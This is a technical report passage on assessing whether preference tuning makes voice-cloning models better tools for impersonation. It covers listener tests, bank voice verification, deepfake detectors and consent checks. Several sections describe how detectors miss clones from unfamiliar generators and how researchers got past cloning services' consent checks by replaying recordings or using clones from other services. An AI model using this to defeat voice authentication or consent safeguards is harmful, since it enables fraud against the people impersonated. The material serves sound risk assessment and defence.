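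An assessor can test deception more directly with a role-play. Participants agree to take part in a study of telephone requests, and each hears one request, either in a stranger's voice or in a clone of someone they know, made by the base model or the tuned model. They then choose whether to comply, ask a question, or hang up and call the person on a known number. The difference in compliance between the stranger's voice and the base model's clone shows how much a familiar voice contributes, and the difference between the two clones shows what tuning adds. Participants can't lose money in a role-play, so these differences are more informative than the overall compliance rate.

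### What listeners made of tuned models

Few published experiments have tested the same model on listeners with and without preference tuning. The oldest discussed here is in *Seed-TTS*, from 2024. Evaluators heard a reference clip and then two clones. They preferred the tuned model's clone 44.1% of the time and the base model's 30.9%, with 25% ties. Excluding ties, the tuned model won 59% of the time.

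The result doesn't establish that the tuned clones were better likenesses, because evaluators judged speaker similarity and expressiveness in a single answer. SIM rose by only 0.004 in English, so much of the preference may have come from the delivery or from fewer mistakes. The scores are also hard to interpret as measures of likeness. On a scale from −2 to +2, the base model scored −0.07 against genuine English recordings, and the tuned model scored +0.14 against the base. If such scores could be added, the tuned clones would score +0.07 against the genuine recordings. Evaluators may well prefer a clone to a genuine recording, but the clone can't be a closer likeness of the speaker.

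In *LatinX*, Chary and Arjona Ramírez (2025) used DPO on a model that translates speech while keeping the speaker's voice. In each training pair, the preferred recording had both fewer word errors and a higher SIM. SIM rose from 0.43 to 0.46 across five languages, but a pool of 306 listeners, asked about likeness and naturalness separately, rated the tuned clones slightly lower for likeness.

That drop, from 3.63 to 3.54 out of 5, is within the margin of error. Each average has a margin of ±0.08, so if the two are independent, the change is −0.09 ± 0.11. Tuning may have made the likeness a little worse or left it the same, but an improvement of more than about 0.02 is unlikely. The rise in SIM is weak evidence of a closer likeness, because TitaNet, the encoder used to measure it, was also used to choose the training pairs. A high SIM also doesn't guarantee a high listener rating. A competing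 model, XTTSv2, had a SIM of 0.55, well above tuned LatinX's, but listeners rated it only 3.24.

In the third comparison, likeness and preference moved in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-TTS and their expressive version the same flat reference clips, then asked 20 listeners to compare the outputs.

| Model | What listeners judged | Base | Tuned | Change in English SIM |
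|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS | Likeness and expressiveness together | Preferred 30.9% | Preferred 44.1% | +0.004 |
| LatinX | Likeness, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.54 | +0.03 (five languages) |
| LatinX | Naturalness, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.35 | |
| Expressive Qwen3-TTS | Overall preference, flat clips | Preferred 25.7% | Preferred 67.4% | −0.13 |
| Expressive Qwen3-TTS | Likeness, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.80 | |

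Listeners strongly preferred speech that they rated as less like the speaker. A developer who published only the preference result or only the similarity result would mislead an assessor. Hu and colleagues also found that, with the original model, listeners preferred clones made from lively clips to clones made from flat ones by 75.7% to 19.2%. So this tuning probably helps an impersonator most when they have only a flat recording.

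Voxtral's 68.4% win rate over ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 doesn't belong in the table, because the two models differ in far more than tuning. To isolate tuning's contribution, we would need to know how often the untuned Voxtral would have won, but *Voxtral TTS* compares the checkpoints before and after DPO only on automatic measures. The results by language don't suggest a close link between tuning's effect on word errors and the win rate. Voxtral won 79.8% of comparisons in Hindi, where tuning had increased word errors, but only 49.4% in Dutch, where tuning had reduced them.

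### A test with people who know the speaker

To measure impersonation uplift, an assessor needs listeners who know the person being cloned. Speakers can volunteer with a few friends, relatives or colleagues, and everyone should agree in writing to the cloning and to the kind of speech they will hear. A parent, for example, shouldn't hear a clone of their child's voice screaming without having agreed to it. The assessor should delete the clones afterwards.

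Each listener hears 16 short recordings in random order and answers the question "Is this the person you know?" for each one. Four come from the base model and four from the tuned model. Four are genuine recordings of the person, made on a different day from the reference clip, and four are recordings of a stranger of similar age, accent and pitch. The genuine recordings show how often the listener recognises the real person under these conditions, and the recordings of the stranger show whether the listener says yes to everyone.

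All 16 recordings go through the same simulated telephone line, so that listeners can't use the line's sound quality to pick out the clones. The recordings should also contain comparable sentences, including some that sound spontaneous, because clean read speech favours the clones. As in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, the assessor shouldn't mention AI until the listener has finished. The listener can then hear the recordings again and identify those that sound synthetic, as a separate measure of naturalness.

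A real caller may also tell the victim whose voice to expect, as Del Mastro's caller did. Half of the listeners could therefore hear an introduction such as "your brother left this message" before every recording. This will probably increase "yes" answers to all four kinds of recording, including the stranger's. If these listeners answer "yes" to the base clone as often as to the genuine recordings, a closer likeness can add little to the success of that kind of fraud.

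### How many trials it takes

Suppose that listeners accept 75% of the base model's clones and the assessor wants to detect a rise to 80%. With independent answers, the number needed for each model is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With p₀ = 0.75 and p₁ = 0.80, n is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3475/0.0025, or about 1,090 answers per model.

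Real answers aren't independent, because some listeners are more lenient, meaning they say "same" more readily. In the statistical model Barrington and colleagues fitted to their data, a listener one standard deviation more lenient than average would say "same" about 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the average listener. Two answers from one listener would then have a correlation of roughly 0.1. If each listener gave 20 answers about only one of the models, the assessor would need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many answers as if they were independent, or about 3,160 per model. Playing both models to every listener avoids most of this increase, because a lenient listener is lenient towards both.

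Extra listeners can't make up for having too few speakers, though. If the true uplift varies between speakers with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, which a pilot study should check, the number of answers needed depends on the number of speakers.

| Speakers | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|
| 31 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 60 | 2,280 |
| 100 | 1,590 |
| 200 | 1,290 |

A practical design would have 100 speakers, each with four listeners who know them. Each listener would hear four recordings from each model, giving 1,600 answers per model. Including the genuine recordings and the recordings of strangers, the 400 listeners would give 6,400 answers. The test will need more if some listeners react to tuning differently from others.

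A test of this size would have a 95% margin of error of about ±3.5 points. If the measured uplift were one point, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −2.5 to +4.5, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not show that tuning was harmless. To rule out a rise of five points, an assessor should check whether the top of that range is below five.

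## Testing against voice authentication and deepfake detectors

When an organisation authenticates callers by voice, a small gain in speaker similarity can make the system accept a voice it would otherwise have rejected. The system may also run a detector for synthetic speech, and almost nothing is known about how preference tuning a speech model affects how well those detectors catch its output.

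### Scores, thresholds and errors

A customer enrols by recording some speech, often a set phrase repeated several times, and the system stores a speaker vector computed from the recording. On a later call, it compares the caller's vector with the stored one and accepts the caller if the similarity reaches the threshold.

The system makes a false rejection when it turns away the real customer and a false acceptance when it lets in somebody else. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. The EER is convenient for comparing systems, but a bank that mainly fears fraud would set a higher threshold than the one where the two rates are equal.

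A false acceptance rate also means little unless we know who the impostors were. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a verifier's threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, or one impostor in 10,000. At that threshold, the verifier accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones from three open-source systems. Their abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but they trained this one themselves. They also trained the cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech per person, so zero-shot clones made from a few seconds of speech might be accepted less often.

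### How much a small gain could matter

The following example is invented, apart from the clones' average scores. Suppose a bank's threshold is 0.70 and the scores of clones follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. Before tuning the average is 0.635 and afterwards 0.667, the figures that Tian and colleagues reported for DPO. (Gao and colleagues found a rise of the same size, 0.032, on difficult sentences.) The share of clones that the bank accepts is:

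acceptance = 1 − Φ((threshold − average)/0.08)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. The threshold is 0.81 standard deviations above the base model's mean and 0.41 above the tuned model's, so the acceptance rate rises from about 21% to 34%.

To see what other thresholds would do, suppose also that genuine customers score 0.78 on average, with the same spread.

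| Threshold | Genuine customers rejected | Base clones accepted | Tuned clones accepted | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | under 0.1% | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| 0.60 | 1% | 67% | 80% | 13 points |
| 0.70 | 16% | 21% | 34% | 13 points |
| 0.80 | 60% | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

Tuning matters most when the threshold lies near the clones' typical score. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would stop nearly all the clones but also turn away most of the bank's customers.

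The spread matters too. With the spreads estimated earlier from Tian and colleagues' samples, the uplift at 0.70 was only seven points.

Results from Hong, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the invented example is not exaggerated. Average similarity was 0.558 for the cloning system that their verifier accepted least often and 0.679 for the one it accepted most often. Between these two systems, acceptance rose by about 3.3 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in similarity, compared with 4.1 in the invented example. But this compares different cloning systems, not one system before and after tuning.

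The assessor has to measure directly how often a real bank's system accepts clones, because this can't be calculated from a published SIM. The bank's system compares the clone with an enrolment recording that the impersonator has probably never heard, so copying the reference clip's room or microphone doesn't help. Its encoder may be unrelated to the one that guided the tuning, and a telephone line can lower the scores of clones and customers by different amounts.

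### A second check for synthetic speech

A detector classifies speech as human or machine-produced, regardless of whose voice it is. King distinguishes anti-spoofing, which protects an automated system, from deepfake detection, which warns a human listener, but the technology is essentially the same. Many current detectors consist of a general-purpose speech network and a small classifier, trained together on genuine and synthetic recordings. They rely on accidental traces of synthesis, whereas watermark detectors detect a signal the developer added.

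A bank needs both checks, because a verifier may accept a good clone and a detector will accept any human impostor. An assessor has to run both on the same recordings, because the number of clones that pass both can't be worked out from the separate error rates. Suppose a verifier accepts 340 of 1,000 clones and a detector misses 300. If the two errors were independent, about 102 clones would pass both checks. If the clones most similar to the target voice were also the cleanest recordings, as many as 300 could pass. If the features that raised similarity also made the clones easier to detect, the number could be close to zero.

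Every detector will also label some genuine speech as fake, which King considers a fundamental difficulty. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of them from clones, and its detector catches 90% of the clones but wrongly flags 2% of the genuine calls. It will raise about 20,000 alarms, of which 90 will be for clones. The bank could reasonably respond to an alarm by asking for more proof of identity, but it couldn't simply refuse the call.

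### What the ASVspoof 5 competition found

The main public test of these systems is ASVspoof, a series of research competitions. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, report results from 53 teams on English audiobook recordings by almost 2,000 speakers. Some teams built detectors and others built verifiers that also resist synthetic speech. The organisers scored the verifiers by a weighted cost, where lower is better:

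cost = 1.58 × (share of genuine speakers rejected) + 0.16 × (share of human impostors accepted) + 0.84 × (share of synthetic recordings accepted)

By this formula, the invented verifier with its threshold at 0.70 would score 0.43 against base clones and 0.54 against tuned ones if it accepted no human impostors. The best entry scored 0.28 when teams could train only on a restricted set of recordings, and 0.07 when they could also use networks pretrained on large collections of speech. For example, a system would score 0.07 if it rejected 2% of genuine speakers and accepted 4.5% of synthetic recordings and no human impostors.

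These are good results, but the organisers calculated them at whichever threshold turned out best for each system, whereas a bank must choose its threshold in advance. The detector that best separated genuine from synthetic speech in the less restricted category classified every recording the same way at the threshold the organisers had fixed beforehand. Wang and colleagues found that this detector's scores were on the wrong scale, a problem the EER does not reveal, and that a simple conversion greatly improved its decisions.

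The detectors also did much worse on other collections of speech. Four of the top five teams in the less restricted category agreed to further tests. Their detectors had EERs of 3.3% to 4.3% on a sample from the competition. On five other collections the EERs were 10.2% to 26.6%, apart from one result of 6.9%. Some of these collections date from 2015 and 2019, so the detectors did worse even on synthetic speech older than the speech they were trained on. In the restricted category, the hardest system to detect used an old method, joining fragments of recorded speech, while two modern zero-shot systems were among the easiest. Whether a detector was trained on similar speech seems to matter more than how advanced the generator is.

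Detectors in the competition performed worst on recordings that had passed through a neural codec. Wang and colleagues point out that a codec can leave traces in genuine speech much like those in synthetic speech. If telephone and meeting software adopts neural codecs widely, detectors that rely on these traces will flag more real callers as synthetic.

### Generators the detector has not met

In *TWINSHIFT*, Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025) measured separately how new generators and new speakers affect deepfake detectors. They trained four detectors on genuine speech and on clones from one system, F5-TTS, then tested them with familiar and unfamiliar speakers and generators.

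| Generator | Speakers | Average EER |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Seen in training | 1.0% |
| Seen in training | New | 5.2% |
| New | Seen in training | 39.6% |
| New | New | 54.8% |

New speakers alone made little difference, but a new generator brought the detectors' performance close to chance. An EER above 50% means the detectors tended to rate the clones as more genuine than the real recordings. These results are close to a worst case, because a commercial detector would be trained on many generators.

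More varied training data helps only partly. The detector in the experiment by Hong, Jiang and colleagues was trained on three cloning systems, and its EER rose from 0.83% on those three to 24.84% when the test also included speech from eight others. The larger test had only 326 recordings, so the second figure is imprecise. In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025), the best detectors for two recent text-to-speech systems had similar EERs of 24.94% and 30.86%. In *Towards Robust Speech Deepfake Detection via Human-Inspired Reasoning*, Dvirniak, Kushnir and colleagues (2026) trained an audio language model to explain its verdicts. It often described speech from high-quality systems that were not in its training data as genuine.

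*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) is probably the most relevant test for tuned models. Sharma and Wang ran eight pretrained detectors on speech from ten recent systems, including Qwen3-TTS, GLM-TTS and CosyVoice 3. The best detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 28.98%, and four had EERs of 47% or more. With ordinary processing, such as compression or background noise, the best detector's EER ranged from 17.4% to 48.4%. Reducing the recordings to roughly telephone bandwidth raised it only from 26.7% to 29.5%.

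None of the eight detectors had been updated for the new generators. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a report by a company that sells detectors, says that nine of 11 downloadable detectors scored between 48% and 63% accuracy on another benchmark, where guessing would give about 50%. It attributes this to outdated training data and presents it as the reason to buy a commercial product. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but Sharma and Wang's results support the claim about downloadable detectors. Vendors can retrain their products more often, so a bank's detector may well do better than these figures.

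### Whether better speech is harder to detect

Preference tuning aims to make speech more natural, which might leave fewer traces of synthesis. *ShiftySpeech* (2025) gives some support for this. Across a range of vocoders, a detector tended to make more errors on speech that was predicted to sound more natural, with a correlation between predicted naturalness and EER of 0.58 to 0.89, depending on the kind of recording.

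However, later versions of the same models were no harder to detect in *RVCBench* (2026), which lists EERs for earlier and later versions of three families of speech models. With the three detectors compared here, most later versions were much easier to detect than their predecessors. In one family, the three detectors' EERs fell from 37% to 10%, from 34% to 5% and from 17% to 4%. Later versions presumably sound at least as good, so sound quality alone can't determine how easy a model is to detect. They also differ from their predecessors in many ways besides tuning.

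No published study appears to compare how well detectors recognise speech from the same model before and after preference tuning. The closest is *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (Shin, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which trained F5-TTS further against a network that was learning to tell the model's output from reconstructions of real speech. Like preference tuning, this pushes the model towards speech that is judged more realistic, but it used no preferences, and the training did not involve any of the detectors tested later.

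On audiobook speech, the equal error rate (EER) of one strong detector rose from 15.5% to 19.4%. About half of the rise came from a change in loudness. Speaker similarity (SIM, 0.724 against 0.725) and predicted naturalness (3.38 against 3.41) hardly changed, so the usual scores did not reflect the increase. On another collection, with the kind of speech the detector had been trained on, the EER rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%.

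Shin, Jung and colleagues then retrained the detector on the updated model's output, using recordings from that other collection. Its EER on the audiobook speech fell from 19.4% to 7.5%, well below where it had started. The detector also became better at recognising the original F5-TTS, which it had not seen in retraining, but slightly worse on two of three older benchmarks. The speech model's extra training had therefore changed the traces in its speech without removing them.

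### How banks use voice checks

Some banks let customers log in to telephone banking with a spoken phrase, and some check the voice in the background while the customer talks to an employee. In November 2024 a BBC reporter used a clone of the reporter's own voice to pass the voice checks of two British banks. This shows that real systems can fail, but one person's success isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

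Regulators have mostly discouraged voice checks rather than restricted them. In October 2024 the New York State Department of Financial Services advised the firms it regulates to avoid authenticating people by voice, because deepfakes can imitate voices. Since November 2025 its rules have required those firms to use multi-factor authentication, meaning at least two kinds of proof, for almost everyone who uses their systems. Biometrics still count as one kind, so a bank may combine a voice check with a password or a registered device.

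In April 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued that banks should counter deepfakes with AI tools, including voice analysis. Three months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that it was crazy for financial institutions to still accept a voiceprint as authority to move large sums. Altman also co-founded a company that verifies people by scanning their irises, so he has an interest in alternatives to voice. The two views are compatible if a bank treats the voice as a possible sign of fraud but never as sufficient proof of identity. The evidence on unfamiliar generators supports that use, since a detector that misses a quarter of clones can still be useful if no decision depends on it alone.

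Other biometric checks may not be a safe replacement. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes fraud in which AI imitates a customer's face and behaviour as well as the voice, including typing at an ordinary pace. It helps more to add a requirement that cloning can't satisfy, such as having the customer's own telephone. If 5% of impersonators have the telephone, the rise in acceptance in the invented example, from 21% to 34%, becomes a rise from about 1% to 1.7%. An assessor who reports only the verifier's acceptance rate would overstate the danger to a bank that requires the telephone and understate it for one that relies on voice alone.

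### A before-and-after test

The missing experiment would take fairly little extra work, because it can reuse the speakers, clips and texts from the protocol for measuring uplift. Besides the base checkpoint and the tuned model, it needs a control model: the base checkpoint after a similar amount of ordinary training without preferences. Detectors perform poorly on anything unfamiliar, so almost any change to a model might raise their error rates. Only a difference between the tuned model and the control would suggest that the preferences themselves had an effect.

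The test should include at least three speaker verifiers, none of which uses an encoder from the preference tuning, and each speaker should enrol by telephone. The assessor must set the thresholds at a false acceptance rate that the test has enough trials to establish. If a verifier accepts no one in n independent impostor trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Establishing a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

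The detectors should include recent commercial ones, with their owners' permission, and each should use a threshold that flags a fixed share of genuine calls, such as 2%. All recordings should have the same loudness and pass through the same simulated telephone line. Some genuine recordings should also pass through the speech model's own codec or vocoder. If a detector flags these as often as it flags the clones, it is reacting to the processing, and its results are weak evidence about the effect of the tuning.

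The main result for each model is the share of recordings that a verifier accepts and a detector misses. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a research competition, ImageCLEF 2026, that had teams imitate 16 speakers and multiplied a score for quality and similarity by the speech's success at evading detectors. An assessor should publish the components separately, because the combined score can stay the same while likeness improves and detection gets easier. The assessor also shouldn't adjust the model in response to the detectors' results, as a competitor would, because that would create a more dangerous model and the test would no longer measure the effect of ordinary preference tuning.

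Finally, the assessor retrains the detectors on some of the tuned model's speech and tests them again on different speakers. If their error rates come back down, as they did for Shin, Jung and colleagues, the developer can limit the harm by giving samples to detector makers before release. This works best for a model that stays on the developer's servers. If the weights are open, anyone can tune the model further, and the detectors would then need samples from versions the developer has never seen.

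## Checking that the speaker has consented

Some voice cloning services use speaker verification, which banks use to confirm a caller's identity, to check that the person whose voice a user wants to copy has agreed. This check could stop an impersonator before the service generates any speech. However, most such checks rely on a voice as proof that its owner is present, and voice cloning has made that proof much weaker.

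### What each kind of check establishes

The table lists the checks roughly from weakest to strongest. Blocklists come last because they block certain voices no matter who asks, without testing consent.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Cost to honest users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | The user claimed to have permission | A few seconds | The user lies |
| Recorded consent sentence | Someone spoke words of consent | The speaker must make a recording | Synthetic speech can supply the sentence |
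| Live random phrase, matched to the reference clip | A voice like the one in the clip spoke new words during the session | The speaker must be present and able to read aloud | A fast, accurate clone can also speak new words |
| Identity documents | Who the customer is | Less privacy, and no access for people without documents | Stolen identities; no evidence about the speaker |
| Vetted customers | A known organisation is answerable for misuse | Individuals and small firms may get no access | A dishonest employee or a stolen account |
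| Blocklist of public figures | The clip doesn't closely match a listed voice | People who sound like a listed person may be refused | Imperfect matching; no protection for private people |

ElevenLabs uses different checks for instant and professional voice cloning. Instant cloning works from a short sample, and users only have to confirm before each upload that they have the necessary rights. Professional cloning trains a dedicated model on at least 30 minutes of speech. The user must also read a displayed text aloud within 10 seconds, and the company compares the voice with the uploaded speech. A user who fails five times has to ask for a manual check.

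The company says it checks professional clones more strictly because they sound more like the speaker. But the instant product suits a fraudster who has only a short clip, and its clones can be good. The realistic clones that Lavan and colleagues tested were made from about four minutes of speech, which is too little for professional cloning.

Strict checks can also exclude people who have permission. ElevenLabs' *Voice Cloning*, a set of help pages, limits professional clones to the user's own voice, even if another person has agreed to be cloned. A studio therefore can't make one on an actor's behalf. People who have already lost the ability to speak, who may have the best reason to want a clone, can't read a phrase aloud. To help them, a service needs a manual procedure based on other evidence, such as medical documents and old recordings from the family.

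OpenAI vets customers and requires a recorded sentence from the speaker. Only eligible customers can make a voice from a recording, and each organisation can make at most 20. The speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, and the request fails if the wording differs or the sample contains a different voice. Any customer can create a voice from a written description without a consent recording, but OpenAI tells them not to ask for an imitation of a named person. In 2025 Google set similar conditions for its cloning service, Chirp 3, requiring customers to get approval and the speaker to read a fixed sentence.

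Microsoft has speakers state their name and the name of the company that will use their recordings. OpenAI's consent sentence names neither the speaker nor the company, so Microsoft's recording would be better evidence in a dispute about which company the speaker had agreed to work with. Neither sentence limits what the clone may later be used to say. A voice actor who agreed to narrate training videos might object to hearing the clone in a political advertisement.

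A random phrase prevents a user from reusing an old recording. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a design from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A language model writes two new sentences for each session. One gives consent and names the cloning model, and the other adds a variety of speech sounds. The speaker reads both into a microphone, and cloning starts only if a speech recogniser's transcript matches them. The recording then becomes the reference clip, so the system doesn't need to compare two voices. Hugging Face acknowledges that another speech model could produce the required words.

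The longer a blocklist is, the more honest users it wrongly blocks. If a matching system wrongly links an ordinary user to any given listed person 0.1% of the time, and the errors are independent, a list of 1,000 people would block 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, of honest users. Even an error rate of 0.01% would block about 10%. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, tested a filter that substituted another person's clip whenever the user's clip resembled a blocked speaker. With one blocked speaker and the encoder's default threshold, average similarity for everyone else fell from 0.87 to 0.63, about what a substituted voice scores, so the filter had evidently mistaken nearly everyone for the blocked speaker.

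A blocklist can also fail to protect the people on it. ElevenLabs banned cloning politicians' voices after the New Hampshire robocall, but 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reports that the service still produced a clone of Biden's. Even a perfectly enforced list would not protect Del Mastro's daughter, because no company would think to include her.

### The Consumer Reports test

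In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning services. Brookman (2025) described the test to a Senate subcommittee two months later in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. The researchers chose free or inexpensive services with a range of safeguards and tried to clone an employee's voice on each from publicly available audio, as a stranger could.

| Service | Consent check | Result | Details needed for an account |
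|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User's own declaration | Cloned easily | More than a name and email address |
| Speechify | User's own declaration | Cloned easily | Name, email address or both |
| PlayHT | User's own declaration | Cloned easily | Name, email address or both |
| Lovo | User's own declaration | Cloned easily | Name, email address or both |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | Check failed, but clone was poor | More than a name and email address |
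| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Somewhat effective | Name, email address or both |

Accounts of Resemble AI's check differ. Brookman describes a required phrase, while NBC Miami reports that the audio had to be recorded in real time and that the researchers met this requirement by playing an existing recording. NBC's version fits the result better, because existing public audio is unlikely to contain a required phrase. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) adds that the clone was not compelling, which may be why Brookman doesn't count it among the four successes.

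Descript's consent statement was harder to fake unless the impersonator had a voice clone from another service. A year earlier, researchers had used such clones to pass the consent checks of three services, including Descript (Michigan Public, 2024).

The test shows that a stranger could clone a voice at several well-known companies. The researchers picked the six companies to represent different practices, so four out of six isn't an estimate of how common this is across the market. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study relied partly on companies' own reports and that some companies never replied. The researchers also didn't test whether the clones would deceive anyone.

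Consumer Reports recommended that companies require speakers to read a unique script, and that they collect customers' payment card details so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording. It also wanted cloning tools to refuse text containing phrases common in scams. Such a filter would restrict what a cloned voice can be used to say, which a consent check can't do, but it might also block a novelist's kidnapping scene or a bank's fraud-awareness course.

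Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test, and there is little public evidence that the weakest checks have improved. ElevenLabs now blocks celebrity and other high-risk voices, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. For other voices, the archived safety policy leaves users to obtain consent and doesn't specify how ElevenLabs verifies it. The company also threatens to ban people who evade its voice verification, but that verification applies to professional cloning. Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in July 2025.

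### Why better clones weaken the check

A consent check that compares voices is a speaker verification system, so an impersonator who already has a good clone of someone's voice can use it to fake that person's consent. Anything that brings clones' similarity scores closer to the acceptance threshold makes the check less reliable, including preference tuning that rewards similarity to the target speaker.

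The invented bank from the previous section shows the possible size of the effect. At a threshold of 0.70, its verifier accepted 21% of the base model's clones and 34% of the tuned model's. If a consent check with the same error rates allowed five attempts, as the ElevenLabs check does, and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be:

base: 1 − 0.79⁵ = 69%

tuned: 1 − 0.66⁵ = 87%

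Real attempts aren't independent, so both figures are probably too high. Still, the example shows that the number of attempts can matter more than the tuning. With a single attempt, the tuned clones would pass 34% of the time, about half as often as the base clones would with five attempts.

If the tuned model can be used only after passing the developer's consent check, an impersonator has to pass the check with a clone made elsewhere, so tuning doesn't weaken it. Tuning does weaken the check if the developer also publishes the weights or sells a less protected version, because the impersonator can then make the clone with the tuned model. A company that protects one cloning product with a tick-box and another with voice matching should therefore test whether clones from the first pass the check on the second.

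An impersonator who already has a clone that can pass the consent check may not need the protected model, unless it offers something more, such as better emotional delivery. If the service clones the voice from the consent recording itself, as in the Hugging Face design, the new clone would also be based on synthetic speech and might sound less like the real person. Services that accept a separate reference clip lack this protection, because an impersonator can submit a genuine clip with a synthetic consent recording.

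Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the consent check's speaker encoder out of the tuning, so that training doesn't directly teach the model to pass the check. Adding a detector for synthetic speech or raising the check's threshold would also stop some clones, but either would turn away more people who have consented.

An assessor should measure how often the check accepts clones from the base and tuned models, how often it accepts people with similar voices, and how often it rejects speakers who have consented. The consenting speakers should include people with speech impairments and people recording on cheap phones. For high-risk uses, it is safer to add proof that doesn't depend on the voice, such as confirmation from an account that the service has already verified as the speaker's.

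### Laws on using someone's voice

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect in July 2024. It gives everyone, not only celebrities, a right in their own voice, and it covers simulations as well as recordings. People can sue anyone who knowingly makes their voice available to the public without permission. They can also sue the supplier of a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A general text-to-speech model may fall outside that wording because it has many lawful uses, but a court might consider how the developer advertised it.

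The United States has no equivalent federal law. The NO FAKES bill would create one, and its sponsors introduced a revised version on 20 May 2026. The bill text from the U.S. Congress would give each individual the right to authorise the use of their voice in a digital replica. According to *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a summary by the campaign group Free Speech Coalition, the bill also covers AI tools designed primarily to replicate specific real people without their authorisation. Online platforms would face damages of at most $25,000 per work if they followed the bill's rules on removing unauthorised replicas, compared with up to $750,000 if they didn't. The sponsors state in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, that the bill would override future state laws on the subject.

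The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, according to the senator's office (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Congress can still pass the bill, but it will lapse if that doesn't happen before the current session ends in early January 2027.

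In 2025 the Danish government proposed changing copyright law to ban publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without their consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for parody and satire. The government planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026, but developers would need to check what parliament finally adopted.

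These laws would do little against the frauds described earlier. The Tennessee and Danish rules mainly concern making an imitation available to the public, and a telephone call to one parent may not count. Fraud is already a crime, and a victim can rarely sue an unidentified caller. The laws matter more to companies that can be identified, which now have a stronger reason to keep evidence that speakers consented.

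### Open weights and speaker poisoning

A consent check can't stop someone who runs a model on their own computer, because the check is a separate program that controls whether a clip reaches the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. Resemble AI, for example, checks recordings on its own service, but in 2025 it published the weights of a cloning model, Chatterbox. Hugging Face's example consent sentences mention Chatterbox, but its consent gate works only on websites that choose to install it.

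A developer can instead try to build the refusal into the model's weights. Lertpetchpun and colleagues call their version speaker poisoning. They further trained StyleTTS2, an open voice-cloning model, so that it would no longer reproduce the voices of chosen people. In about half of the training examples, they replaced the reference clip with one from a person on the removal list but kept the original speaker's voice as the target. The model thus learned to produce somebody else's voice when given a removed person's clip.

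Lertpetchpun and colleagues measured the error as a squared distance. Let z be the vector for the voice that the model produces, r the vector for the permitted target voice, and f the vector for a removed voice. The basic loss is ‖z − r‖². The strongest variant adds a penalty when the model receives a removed person's clip:

penalty = max(0, ‖z − r‖² − ‖z − f‖² + 0.3)

If the squared distance is 0.2 to the permitted voice and 0.4 to the removed one, the penalty is 0.1. The penalty falls to zero once the squared distance to the removed voice is at least 0.3 greater than that to the permitted one.

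The next table shows the results for the variant with the penalty, using speakers from the model's original training data. Separation is the probability that a randomly chosen clone of a permitted speaker is more similar to its reference clip than a randomly chosen clone of a removed speaker is to its own. It ranges from 0.5 at chance level to 1 for perfect separation.

| People removed | SIM, permitted speakers | SIM, removed speakers | Separation | WER, removed speakers | Predicted naturalness, removed speakers |
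|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 2.7% | 4.27 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 7.9% | 3.38 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 3.9% | 4.01 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 5.3% | 3.74 |

Removing one person worked well. Clones of the removed speaker scored below 0.63 for similarity, the score when a filter substituted a different person's clip, while clones of other speakers kept their likeness. Word errors also rose, which suggests that the model was partly producing damaged speech rather than a clean imitation of somebody else. The damaged speech matters little if only impersonators supply the removed person's voice, but it would matter to an innocent user who happened to sound similar.

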